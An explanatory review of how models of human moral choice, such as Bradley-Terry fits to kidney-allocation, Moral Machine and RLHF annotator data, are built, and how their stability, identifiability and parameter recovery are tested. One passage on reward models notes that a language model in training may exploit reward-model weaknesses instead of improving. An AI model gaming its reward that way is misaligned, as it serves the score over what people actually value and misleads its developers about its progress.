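# Testing models of human moral choice before AI systems are trained on them

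## How models of moral choice are built and used in training

A model of moral choice is a mathematical rule that takes a description of two or more options and returns the probability that a person will pick each one. Psychologists and computer scientists fit these rules to people's answers to questions such as which of two patients should get a donated kidney, or whom a driverless car should spare when its brakes fail. The models describe how people choose, which may not be how they ought to choose.

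Models of moral choice also have a practical use. Once researchers have fitted a model to a few thousand answers, a computer can apply it to cases that no participant saw. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) explain why this is useful in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. A self-driving car about to crash has no time to consult a person. Matching donors to patients across a whole kidney exchange is too complex for people to compute, and the moral question is hard to separate from the computation.

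### From answers to weights

Most studies collect paired choices, in which a participant reads short descriptions of two options and picks one. Both descriptions cover the same few features. In a question about who should get a kidney, the options are patients, and the features might be how many dependants each has and how many years of life a transplant would add. The simplest model multiplies each of a patient's features by a weight and adds the results into a score. The weights are parameters, meaning numbers the researcher estimates from the data.

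Suppose patient A has 2 dependants and would gain 10 years of life, while patient B has no dependants and would gain 15. If the chooser's weights are 0.6 per dependant and 0.1 per year of life, A scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.2 and B scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × 15 = 1.5, so A is ahead by 0.7. For this chooser, one dependant counts as much as six years of life, since the ratio of the weights is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6.

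A rule that always picked the higher score would predict A every time, and real people are less regular than that. They misread a question or change their minds. Modellers call this irregularity choice noise, and they allow for it by turning the score difference into a probability. The usual formula is the logistic choice rule:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A difference of 0.7 gives A a probability of about 0.67, so the model predicts that the person will choose A about two times in three. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Doubling both weights would not change the trade-off between dependants and years, but it would raise the probability of A to 0.80. The overall size of the weights therefore reflects how consistently the person chooses. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the prediction, because the formula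 uses only the difference between them.

Statisticians call this rule for paired comparisons the Bradley-Terry model. An equivalent version gives each option a positive strength p, equal to e raised to the option's score, and sets the chance of choosing A at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). One way to derive the rule is to assume that a random error is added to each score at the moment of choice and that the person picks the option with the higher total. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that errors with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, lead to the logistic formula. Normally distributed errors lead to a similar model, the Thurstone-Mosteller model.

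Maximum likelihood estimation picks the weights that make people's observed answers most probable. Held-out accuracy is the share of choices a model predicts correctly when those choices come from the same source as the fitting data but were not used in fitting. Information criteria subtract a penalty for complexity from a model's fit, so an extra parameter improves the score only if it improves the fit by more than the added penalty.

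### The fitted model as the target

AI developers can use a model of human moral choice in training in two ways, and a mistake in the model does different damage in each. In one, the fitted model is the training target, which the AI system has to match or maximise.

Freedman and colleagues did this for kidney exchanges, in which patients with a willing but medically incompatible donor swap donors with one another. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that yields the most transplants, and several sets can tie. The team wanted to break those ties the way the public would. They asked 100 people online which patient characteristics an allocation policy ought to consider, and kept the three most popular categories: age, health behaviour and general health. Another 289 people then compared every pair among eight fictional patients, making 8,092 choices in total. The Bradley-Terry strengths estimated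 from these choices ranged from 1 for a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank to 0.003 for a 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission. The 30-year-old with the same cancer history scored 0.24. In a simulated exchange, the standard algorithm matched about 62% of patients of every type, while the version that used these strengths to break ties matched the most preferred type nearly twice as often as the least preferred.

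The team used the scores only to break ties, because no participant had compared, for example, two patients of one type with three of another. They present the work as a proof of concept and do not advocate using these weights in a real exchange.

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) makes a bolder proposal, for driverless cars. It uses 18 million paired choices that 1.3 million people made on Moral Machine, a website of crash dilemmas. Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a set of weights to each person's choices, assuming normal rather than logistic noise, and averaged the sets. According to *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), a car in a dilemma would then score each possible outcome by multiplying its features by the averaged weights, and choose the outcome with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues reserve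 this step for emergencies in which every technical solution has failed and the law does not settle the matter.

Both designs represent a whole population with one set of numbers. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, objected to this feature of the earlier kidney work because some participants preferred the patient with the lower score, whom a tie-breaker with fixed scores would never select. The revised version estimates how weights vary across people and draws a new set of weights each time a new patient and donor enter the exchange.

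When the model is the target, a wrong weight directly affects decisions, and someone may miss out on a kidney because of it. But how much harm an error does depends on how the system uses the scores. Freedman and colleagues replaced their estimated strengths with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, and the simulated matches barely changed. A kidney exchange that uses the scores only to break ties seems to need the right order but not accurate magnitudes. A system that had to weigh one high-scoring patient against three lower-scoring ones would need accurate magnitudes as well, and choice probabilities are a poor source for them. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that if people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, it does not follow that saving the young patient is worth nine times as much to society.

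### The model as a decoder

The second use is routine in chatbot training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare two replies to the same prompt and say which is better. The developer predicts these choices only as a means of learning what the annotators value, so that the system can pursue it. To infer a reward from the choices, the developer uses a model of how people choose.

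*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a method that begins with a reward model, a learned function that scores replies in place of human judgment during training. Maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry rule adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its replies score higher, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists Bradley-Terry as the basis of the most common objective for reward models. It also warns that preference labels are not ground truth, since an annotator may reward a wrong answer for its confident tone.

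In this use, the choice model is an assumption about how values turn into choices. If the assumption is false, the developer infers values that people do not hold. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an even split among annotators between two replies means that the replies are about equally good. But annotators may also split evenly because one reply is much worse in a way that is hard to notice, such as a subtle error in fluent prose, and the labels look the same in both cases.

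Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, three replies A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Most annotators favour the better reply in every pair, but they attend far more closely to some pairs than to others. If 60% pick A over B, 60% pick A over C and 88% pick B over C, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to an unlimited number of such choices ranks B first, because B's large margin over C raises its score above A's.

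Optimisation makes such errors more harmful. Reinforcement learning pushes a language model towards whatever replies score highest, including those that score high by mistake. Liu and colleagues explain that a language model in training may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of getting better, which is one reason for the penalty on drift. A kidney exchange, by contrast, scores whichever patients arrive, so a flaw in the scores does harm only when it happens to affect one of their cases.

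Accurate prediction is also less useful for a decoder, which has to identify people's values, than for a model that only breaks ties as the surveyed public would. Tie-breaking mostly requires predicting the public's answers, at least for patients like those in the survey. But Xing proves that many different combinations of values, attention and default habits produce exactly the same choice probabilities, so even perfect prediction would not identify the values.

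### How much a good fit proves

Researchers cannot check an estimate of how much weight a real person gives to dependants, because no record of the true weight exists. Noothigattu and colleagues could check their learning step on simulated voters, whose weights they had set themselves. After 30 comparisons per voter, the estimated weights picked the same winner as the true ones in 84% of test cases, and after 100 comparisons in 92%. The researchers could not repeat the check on the Moral Machine data, because nobody knows which outcome the 1.3 million voters would collectively have chosen. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of choices about humanitarian aid, has so far used only a synthetic population whose preferences its author set. Such checks show that a fitting procedure works on people who choose as the model assumes.

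The most common evidence for a model of real people's moral choices is that it fits those choices well. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) reports 77% accuracy on Moral Machine dilemmas for a small neural network. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) reports 90% held-out accuracy for a model of individual kidney allocation decisions. Ten other kinds of model scored between 83% and 90% on the same 15 participants. A weighted sum, a neural network and a model in which evidence builds up until the person decides all came within a percentage point of the best score, though they are very different accounts of a person's thinking. Cousins and colleagues prefer their model partly because users can inspect it, which they think matters most in domains with no ground truth, such as kidney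 allocation.

Overall agreement between language models and people can hide differences in how they weigh the relevant factors. Nie, Zhang and colleagues found in *MoCa* (2023) that newer language models agreed with people more often on stories about causation and morality, yet gave the underlying factors quite different weights. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far a language model's responses to nine factors lie from the human averages. This measure is more informative than overall agreement, provided the human averages are right.

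The standard criticism of relying on fit comes from *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), in which the psychologists Roberts and Pashler called it a mistake to believe a theory because it closely matches the data. A close match doesn't support a theory that could have matched every plausible outcome. Readers therefore also need to know which results the theory could not have matched, how firmly the data rule out those results, and whether any of them was likely in the first place.

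The kidney model can fit a person who favours patients with dependants or one who disfavours them, because only the sign of the weight changes, so a positive weight is no evidence for the model. But the model does require every dependant to add the same amount. If that amount is 0.6, the person should choose the larger family about 65% of the time, all else being equal, whether the comparison is one dependant against none or two against one. A person who cares only whether a patient has any dependants might choose the larger family 77% of the time in the first comparison and 50% in the second, and Cousins and colleagues cite interviews in which some participants reasoned this way. The two people can't be distinguished with 20 answers to each question, because the margin of error around 65% is about 21 points, but they can be with 400 answers, which reduce the margin to about 5 points.

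Rodgers and Rowe replied to Roberts and Pashler with six theories that, they argued, had gained acceptance through good fits. *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* accepts three of these, including Kepler's, as good practice because anyone could see how the data might have contradicted the theory, but it finds flaws in the three psychological examples. Vanpaemel's *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior* (2020) describes the most common remedy as reporting a model's complexity alongside its fit, which is also the idea behind information criteria. This helps researchers choose among models, but the one they choose may still be wrong.

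Other tests can expose further faults in a model. Researchers can pose the same dilemma twice to see whether people repeat their answers, or simulate choices from known weights to see whether fitting the model recovers those weights. They can check whether a rival model produces the same choices, look for patterns in the prediction errors, and test the model on kinds of choices it wasn't fitted to. For a decoder, they can work out which values it would infer from people who choose differently than it assumes. They can also show the fitted model to the people it describes and ask whether they would want a machine to follow it.

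## Do people give the same answer twice?

A person who chooses patient A over patient B on Monday may choose patient B on Thursday, although nothing about either patient has changed. How often this happens limits how well any model can predict that person's choices. To measure it, researchers use a repeat test, in which they ask the same person the same question on several occasions and count how often the answer changes. They ask other questions in between so that the person does not simply recall the earlier answer.

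### The noise ceiling

Suppose a participant who sees the same question many times picks A 90% of the time and B the rest, in no pattern a model could learn. A model's best strategy is to predict A every time, which will be right 90% of the time. This 90% limit on accuracy is the noise ceiling for that question.

If a participant answers A with probability 0.9 and B otherwise, two of their answers to the same question agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). A model that always predicts A is right 90% of the time, so the ceiling on accuracy is 90%, though the 82% is easy to mistake for it. In general, if two answers agree with probability a, the ceiling is the probability that the person gives their usual answer, which is (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. Agreement of 70%, for example, implies a ceiling of about 82%.

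The ceiling on a model's accuracy for a set of questions is the average of the ceilings for each question, so it depends on how many of them the participant finds hard. The ceiling is lower for a model that makes the same prediction for everybody, because people also disagree with each other. If 70% of the answers to a question are A, such a model can be right at most 70% of the time on that question.

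### Ten sessions of kidney choices

Psychologists already had some evidence that people change their moral answers. In a study of sacrificial dilemmas, where participants decide whether to sacrifice some people to save others, 8–20% reversed their verdict. But in surveys meant for AI training, participants usually choose which of two people to favour. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports the first of two repeat studies on such choices.

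Participants chose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 comparisons per session. Six of the comparisons appeared in every session, with the features in a new order and the patients' positions on the screen sometimes swapped. The researchers designed three of the six to be easy and three to divide people. After exclusions, only 19 people remained in one experiment and 52 in the other.

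On the easy cases, participants gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. On controversial cases, they gave a different answer 10–18% of the time according to the paper's abstract, but the results for individual cases that actually split opinion range from 10% to 14%. Five of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any repeated case, while a few chose each patient equally often in a hard one.

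People changed their answers more often when a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their choices gave the two patients similar scores. Carelessness does not explain much of the instability. In the larger experiment, a window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Answers that departed from a person's usual choice also took longer, averaging 13.7 seconds in one case, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice.

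The logistic choice rule predicts this pattern, since two patients with nearly equal scores each have a probability near 0.5 of being chosen. A person's answers to hard cases can therefore change even when the weights behind them stay fixed. This is still a problem for modellers, because hard cases reveal the most about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other, while easy cases get steady answers but reveal little about the weights.

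The results also help in judging reported accuracy. Average stability across all six repeated cases in the larger experiment was 93%. If Cousins and colleagues' cases were about as hard as these, their kidney model's 90% accuracy was within a few points of the highest accuracy a model could reach, so a better model could score only slightly higher.

Boerstler and colleagues also tested whether the rule behind a person's answers changed from one session to the next. They fitted a separate model to each session and used it to predict the answer to every possible comparison. Predictions from two sessions of the same person matched about 80% of the time, while predictions from two different people matched about 74% of the time. Some disagreement is unavoidable when a model is fitted to only 60 answers, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a simulated chooser that followed one fixed rule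 without error. In that case, the predictions matched about 88% of the time.

The researchers take the gap between 88% and 80% as evidence that people change their rule, but their simulated chooser made no random errors. A real person whose weights stayed fixed would still make a few, and these alone would make the models from different sessions agree less. A fairer baseline would be a simulated chooser that makes random errors as often as the participants do.

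### Unstable answers and unstable models

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by several of the same researchers, offers better evidence of real change. Of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks, it analysed the 404 who completed three to five valid sessions, spaced about 45 hours apart. Each session again had 60 comparisons, now between patients described by eight features, and six cases appeared twice in every session.

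The six cases differed in how many trade-offs they involved. In the two simplest, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In one of these, patient A would gain 15 years of life from the transplant and patient B 10, but B had more dependants, a longer wait, no criminal record and the advantage on everything else. In two more cases, two features favoured each patient and the other four were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient.

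Response stability is the percentage of times a participant chose their usual patient when shown a given case. Someone who attended three sessions saw each case six times. If they picked A five times, their response stability is 5/6, or 83%, and their instability is 17%. The lowest possible score is 50%. With so few showings, the measure overstates the stability of erratic people. Someone who chose by coin toss all six times would score about 66% on average, because whichever patient came up more often would count as the usual choice. The overstatement is negligible for someone who gives the same answer 90% of the time.

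Average instability ranged from about 6% to 20% across the cases and was lowest where one feature favored one option and seven favored the other. As in the earlier study, people were less stable on cases that were close calls according to their own fitted weights. People who used many features were also less stable.

Model stability concerns the rule a person seems to follow. Keswani and colleagues fitted a logistic model to each session's answers, had the models for two sessions predict 10,000 random comparisons, and corrected their agreement for chance:

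model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two session models agree on 80% of the comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. It is 1 if their predictions are identical.

The models from two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. The correlation was weak, at −0.12, but it is better evidence that people's weights change than the gap in the earlier study. If the weights were fixed, noise in people's choices should lower agreement equally whether the sessions were two days or eight days apart.

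To look for different kinds of change, the researchers divided participants at the median on each measure, which gave four groups.

| Repeated answers | Session models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features from the start and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then narrowed down in the same way |
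| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and kept shifting weight among them |

The 153 people whose answers and models were both unstable also answered faster than the 55 whose answers were unstable but whose models were stable. Keswani and colleagues suggest that the faster group may have judged each case on its own merits, without trying to be consistent, or may have answered partly at random.

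These 153 people were also the hardest to predict. The researchers trained a Bradley-Terry model for each participant, with a neural network in place of the weighted sum. The error rate on held-out choices was 16 percentage points higher for the people unstable on both measures than for those stable on both. The noise ceiling accounts for at least part of that gap, because even a network that had learned everyone's usual answers perfectly would make more errors on people who often depart from them. The gap also shows that an average accuracy can hide a large group whom the model predicts much less well. Fine-tuning a single language model on everyone's pooled answers narrowed the gap to 5 points, but only because it predicted everybody less accurately.

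When the researchers trained networks on one session and tested them on later ones, error for the least stable group rose with the number of questions since training. The rise was significant for networks trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, and narrowly missed significance for the second. A constant amount of noise cannot cause this rise, because it would lower accuracy equally at every later date. Either people's weights changed, or their answers became noisier during the study.

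### Which answer should a machine follow?

A developer who wants an AI system to reflect a person's values must decide how to handle conflicting answers. Keswani and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on why the answer changed. For the participants who came to rely on one or two features, the early answers are the better guide if they were tired and skipped information to finish sooner, but the later answers are better if they had worked out through practice what mattered most to them. Both explanations could fit the same sequence of choices.

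People who weigh many features and answer inconsistently raise a similar difficulty. If they have not yet formed a view, a developer should keep asking. If they think every case deserves full consideration, it may be right to use their present answers and point out the inconsistencies to them. Boerstler and colleagues add that someone who finds two patients equally deserving may pick either one on different days without changing their view. A system that copied one of those picks would decide something very important to the patients for no real reason.

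The technical remedies that Keswani and colleagues review each take one explanation for granted:

- Giving more weight to recent answers assumes that people's later judgments are better. For a participant who got tired, it favours the worst data.
- Training methods that tolerate noisy labels assume that unusual answers are mistakes. They would resist a real change of mind until the person had expressed it many times.
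- Assistive methods treat the person as still learning what they want, and aim at the view the person will eventually reach. They assume that the person is heading towards a settled view.

Choice data may be able to rule out some explanations for inconsistent answers. Tiredness that builds up during a session should be gone by the next session two days later, while a considered change of mind should last. Researchers could check for ordinary fatigue by comparing answers to the two showings of a case within a session with answers to the same case in different sessions. This could not distinguish a change of mind from boredom with the whole study, because both would persist. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices, but this helps only if people can describe their own decision rules accurately.

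### Answers with no opinion behind them

Even in a large survey, inconsistency can change which answer is more common if some people are more inconsistent than others. If 60% of people usually choose A, 40% usually choose B, and everyone departs from their usual answer 10% of the time, A still gets 58% of the answers. But suppose 55% usually choose A and depart from it 20% of the time, while the other 45% usually choose B and depart from it only 5% of the time. A then gets 46% of the answers, although most people favour it.

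Chatbot developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) face this risk because they pool the judgments of many annotators. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether all of those judgments express preferences. They point out that survey researchers have known since the 1960s about non-attitudes, which are answers people give when they have no opinion but want to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. In 1964 Philip Converse found that for many respondents, answers to the same policy question at different times were almost uncorrelated.

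Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind, and from measurement artefacts, such as ratings from an annotator who misread the task. They would discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask about constructed preferences more carefully, and fix artefacts by repairing the questionnaire or screening the annotators.

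To tell these apart, they recommend repeating items in a later session, rewording them, changing the order of the options and comparing answers on related items. Low agreement on exact repeats points to non-attitudes, and sensitivity to wording points to constructed preferences. For routine work, they suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. This costs little compared with training on bad labels.

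Even together, these checks can't detect every problem. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can repeat their answers perfectly while answering different questions. High repeatability shows that a person is responding consistently to something, but it may not be what the researcher intended.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied their categories to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which one annotator's scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One person scored an ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and later 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps finding it balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes,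 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a real but unsettled opinion.

These cases show that such answers exist, but they are weak evidence about moral judgment. Only four of the 44 involved ethical or political content, and the researchers classified none of those four as a non-attitude. The categories also depend on how the researchers read each exchange. They counted the greetings as non-attitudes because they could not think of any preference someone might have about one, so their method partly produces the finding that non-attitudes are concentrated in trivial content. It is also unclear how common large inconsistencies are in PRISM, because the paper reports them in 20% of similar pairs in its main analysis and about 55% in an appendix.

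### Removing noise or removing people

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate 150 chatbot prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (the greatest potential harm). Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts. If that is right, a routine data-cleaning decision could determine what a chatbot refuses to discuss.

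The figure is less reliable than it looks. For each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority verdict, counting a rating above 50 as a vote for harmful. An appendix reports 17 reversals among the 150 prompts (11%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Together these make 28, or 18.7%, so the headline number may combine the two counts. Drawing from a random half would also reverse some verdicts on borderline prompts, but the researchers don't report how many.

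A bigger problem is how Ghafouri and colleagues define "inconsistent". Each annotator rated each prompt only once, so the researchers couldn't check whether anyone gave the same answer twice. Instead, they grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings and counted a high ratio as inconsistency.

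A careful rater can easily get a high ratio. Suppose one person rates every prompt about self-harm at 80, while another gives 10 to a request for warning signs and 90 to a request for methods. Other things being equal, the measure favours the first person, though the second is paying closer attention to the prompts. Li and colleagues deliberately varied how harmful the prompts were. They had a language model rewrite each of several thousand requests at eleven levels, from benign to clearly harmful, and then selected 150 prompts with an emphasis on the middle of the range.

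The annotators with high ratios gave ratings about 13 points lower on average, so excluding them would make the resulting system stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues describe these annotators' judgments as both unstable and more permissive. Random answering could produce this result, since random ratings average around 50 and would pull down the scores of prompts that most people consider dangerous. Careful annotators who give low ratings to the milder prompts in each theme could also produce it. The researchers found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted the ratio, which is some reassurance that the filter would not exclude a particular social group, though it could still exclude people who judge in a particular way.

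The kidney studies suggest that dropping unstable participants might discard useful information. Those who were unstable on both measures made up more than a third of the sample and took the most features into account. A developer who dropped them would have cleaner data and higher accuracy, but would be modeling the values of people who decide on one or two features. If the unstable participants' quick answers were mostly noise, however, little of value would be lost.

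Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. Held-out accuracy cannot settle this, because removing unpredictable people raises it even if their ratings reflect real views. It would be more useful to show the PluriHarms annotators the same prompts again a week later. If those with high ratios gave much the same ratings as before, the filter would be removing people with a steady and more lenient view of harm, whereas if their ratings varied widely, it would be removing noise.

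## Can the data pin down the parameters?

Even when a person answers consistently, the weights estimated from those answers can be wrong. If two sets of weights predict the same answers, a researcher who has only the answers cannot tell which set describes the person. A parameter is identifiable when different values of it imply different data. If it lacks structural identifiability, even unlimited answers would leave its value open. If it lacks only practical identifiability, unlimited answers would settle its value, but the experiment includes too few questions or the wrong ones. Either problem is most serious for a decoder, which has to identify people's values.

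### Caring little or answering carelessly

Many models of moral choice include a separate parameter for how consistently a person follows their own scores. Modellers call it noise sensitivity or inverse temperature and write it as β. A person with a high β almost always picks the higher score, and a person with a β of zero tosses a coin. If the options differ only in lives saved, and each life has weight w, the model is:

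P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β × w × difference in lives saved))

Suppose one person has β = 2 and w = 0.5, and another has β = 1 and w = 1. The product is 1 for both, so each picks the option that saves one more life with probability 0.73. The first person cares half as much about each life but answers more carefully. No number of answers can tell them apart, because the formula contains only the product. Asking every question twice would not help either, since both people would repeat their first answer 61% of the time.

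With more features, trade-offs can be inferred from the answers, such as the kidney chooser's six years of life per dependant. Only the overall size of the weights remains undetermined, and modellers usually set it by convention. The plain logistic rule sets β to 1. *Mindfulness training reduces slippery slope effects in moral decision-making and moral judgment* uses another convention for a task in which people weigh money against electric shocks to themselves or someone else. It makes the two weights add up to one, with κ on shocks and 1 − κ on money. A person whose unscaled weights are 0.6 for money and 0.2 for shocks gets κ = 0.25 and β = 0.8.

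Such a convention makes it possible to estimate κ, but κ then describes only how a person trades shocks against money. Someone who feels strongly about both and someone who feels mildly about both can have the same κ. Any difference in how strongly they feel ends up in β, where it looks like a difference in how carefully they choose.

Researchers can also make an invariance assumption. For example, if they assume that a person is equally noisy in two conditions, any change in behaviour must come from the weights. Xing proves that different mixtures of values, attention and habit can produce identical choices, which is a structural failure of the same kind with more parameters.

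### What one experiment can settle

Even when the scale is fixed, a short survey may leave a weight very uncertain. For a model with a single weight, the standard error of the estimate is roughly

1 / √(n × d² × p × (1 − p))

where n is the number of questions, d is the difference between the options on the feature, and p is the probability of choosing the higher-scoring option. Take the chooser who gives each dependant a weight of 0.6. After 20 questions in which the patients differ by one dependant, the standard error is about 0.47, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.5. The researcher could not even say whether this person favours patients with dependants. After 400 questions the interval shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.8.

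Better questions can reduce the number of answers needed. When the patients differ by four dependants, 20 answers give as precise an estimate of the weight as about 107 answers do when the patients differ by one. When they differ by ten, the person picks the patient with the larger family 99.8% of the time, so each answer gives hardly more information than it does with a difference of one. The most informative questions combine a large difference in features with an uncertain answer.

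Correlated features cause a further problem. If the patient with more dependants nearly always stands to gain more years of life as well, researchers can use the survey to estimate the two features' combined effect on choices but learn little about either weight.

### Fitting a model to simulated people

Most models have too many parameters for a calculation like this, so researchers use parameter recovery, which is a rehearsal of the experiment with simulated participants:

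1. Choose realistic parameter values, preferably from fits to real people, and keep together the values that occurred together.
2. Simulate choices from those values, with the actual questions and the actual number of answers per person.
3. Fit the model to the simulated choices in the same way as to real ones.
4. Compare the estimates with the values that produced the choices.
5. Look for bias, meaning errors that lean in one direction, and for pairs of estimates whose errors go together.
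6. If recovery is poor, add questions or improve them, and start again.

The fifth step exposes trade-offs like the one between weight and noise. In repeated simulations of one person, when the estimate of β is too high, the estimate of the weight will be too low. Correlating the estimates of real participants is a less direct check, because people who care more may really be more careful. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* uses both this correlation check and parameter recovery. In its models of learning, the tendency to repeat earlier choices did not correlate significantly with noise sensitivity, and recovered values correlated with the true ones at 0.75 to 0.98.

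Researchers usually summarise recovery with this kind of correlation, but a high correlation can hide bias. If three people's true weights are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the estimates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the correlation is a perfect 1, though every estimate is half the true weight. This error doesn't affect a study that only ranks people. But if the fit halves the weight on dependants and gets the weight on years of life right, someone choosing who receives a kidney who values one dependant as much as six years of life will appear to value one dependant as much as three.

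The correlation also depends on how widely the simulated values vary. If estimates typically miss by 0.2 and the true weights have a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation is about 0.71. If the true weights vary five times as widely, the correlation rises to 0.98, although the estimates are no more precise.

Averaging can also make a model look better than it is. *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior* describes a brain-stimulation study that had to distinguish a change in generosity from a change in noise. In its simulations, a greater weight on the other person's interests mainly raised the share of generous choices, while greater noise sensitivity mainly made choices less variable. For the recovery test, the researchers simulated each participant 100 times and averaged the 100 estimates before comparing them with the true value.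 Averaging cancels most of the random error, but a real participant takes part only once, so that error remains in their estimate. The researchers report that every correlation was significant at p < 0.001, which shows that it was above zero but not that it was high.

### Precision that comes from the prior

Bayesian methods combine the data with a prior, a distribution describing which parameter values are plausible before anyone looks at the answers. Priors keep estimates from small samples within a plausible range. They can also produce a narrow interval for a parameter even when the answers contain no information about it.

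Suppose unlimited data show that β × w = 1, and the prior puts β between 0.8 and 1.25. The fit will place w between 0.8 and 1.25 as well. For the careful person with β = 2 and w = 0.5, this interval is narrow and wrong. A recovery test will miss the error if the simulated people all have values of β that are likely under the prior. Researchers can catch it by simulating people far from the centre of the prior, or by changing the prior to see whether the estimates change too.

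Jaffré, Carrillo and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in their model in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*. The model infers how much people value rewards, such as a cookie, and how much they dislike punishments and efforts, from ratings and two kinds of choice. Each of these three tasks has its own slope, which serves as β. Multiplying all the values by some number and dividing all the slopes by it leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, so the priors, centred on 5 for rewards and −5 for punishments and efforts, have to set the scale.

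In a test with 1,000 simulated people, the correlations for the three slopes were 0.91, 0.57 and 0.04. Correlations were high for a person's average value for rewards, punishments or efforts, at 0.88 to 0.91, but only 0.42 to 0.46 for the spread of values within each category. Jaffré and colleagues therefore advise against interpreting the slopes and base their analysis on the averages. The simulated people came from an earlier fit to real participants. If that fit used the same priors, the test could not show whether the priors suit real people, even for the averages.

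### Moral cost in a cheating game

The trade-off between weight and noise also affects a recent study of dishonesty. Benistant, Guigon and colleagues (2026), in *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation*, had people report the result of a die roll, knowing that a false report would always pay more. The simplest model that fitted the choices was:

P(cheat) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(α × extra money + δ))

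Here α is the weight on money and δ is the fixed moral value of cheating, negative for anyone who dislikes it. Doubling β while halving α and δ leaves every probability unchanged, so the choices can't determine the three parameters separately. The ratio −δ/α can still be estimated from them, and it gives the extra sum at which a person is as likely to cheat as not. For someone with the study's average estimates, this sum is about €3.

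Benistant and colleagues simulated 100 sets of choices for each of 28 participants and found that recovery of the moral cost and of β was relatively weak. Recovery improved in a richer model in which people also learn how often others cheat and give that knowledge a conformity weight, γ. The size of the improvement is unclear, because the methods section describes recovery of both parameters as good, while the discussion calls it limited for β and α. Recovery was relatively good for the conformity weights, on which the main conclusion rests. These weights averaged 0.47 when participants watched a dishonest group and about zero when they watched an honest one.

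The extra term cannot have determined the scale of the parameters, because doubling β and halving α, δ and γ still leaves the person's own choices unchanged. The scale most likely came from the fitting software's default priors. The comparison between the two groups is safer than the individual values, since the model gives each person the same β in both conditions.

Priors might also explain a pattern that Benistant and colleagues interpret psychologically. People with a stronger estimated moral cost also had a higher β, which suggests that they chose less randomly. But if the choices determine only the product of moral cost and β, and the priors pull both towards typical values, people with a large product will get high estimates of both, even if moral cost and consistency are unrelated.

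### The same model with different questions

The most systematic evidence on parameter recovery comes from research on intertemporal choice, such as choosing between $100 today and $150 in three months. In *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*, Ballard, Luckman and Konstantinidis (2023) tested 11 models on the questions from three earlier experiments. For each model and experiment, they took 100 parameter combinations from fits to real participants and simulated 100 sets of answers from each combination.

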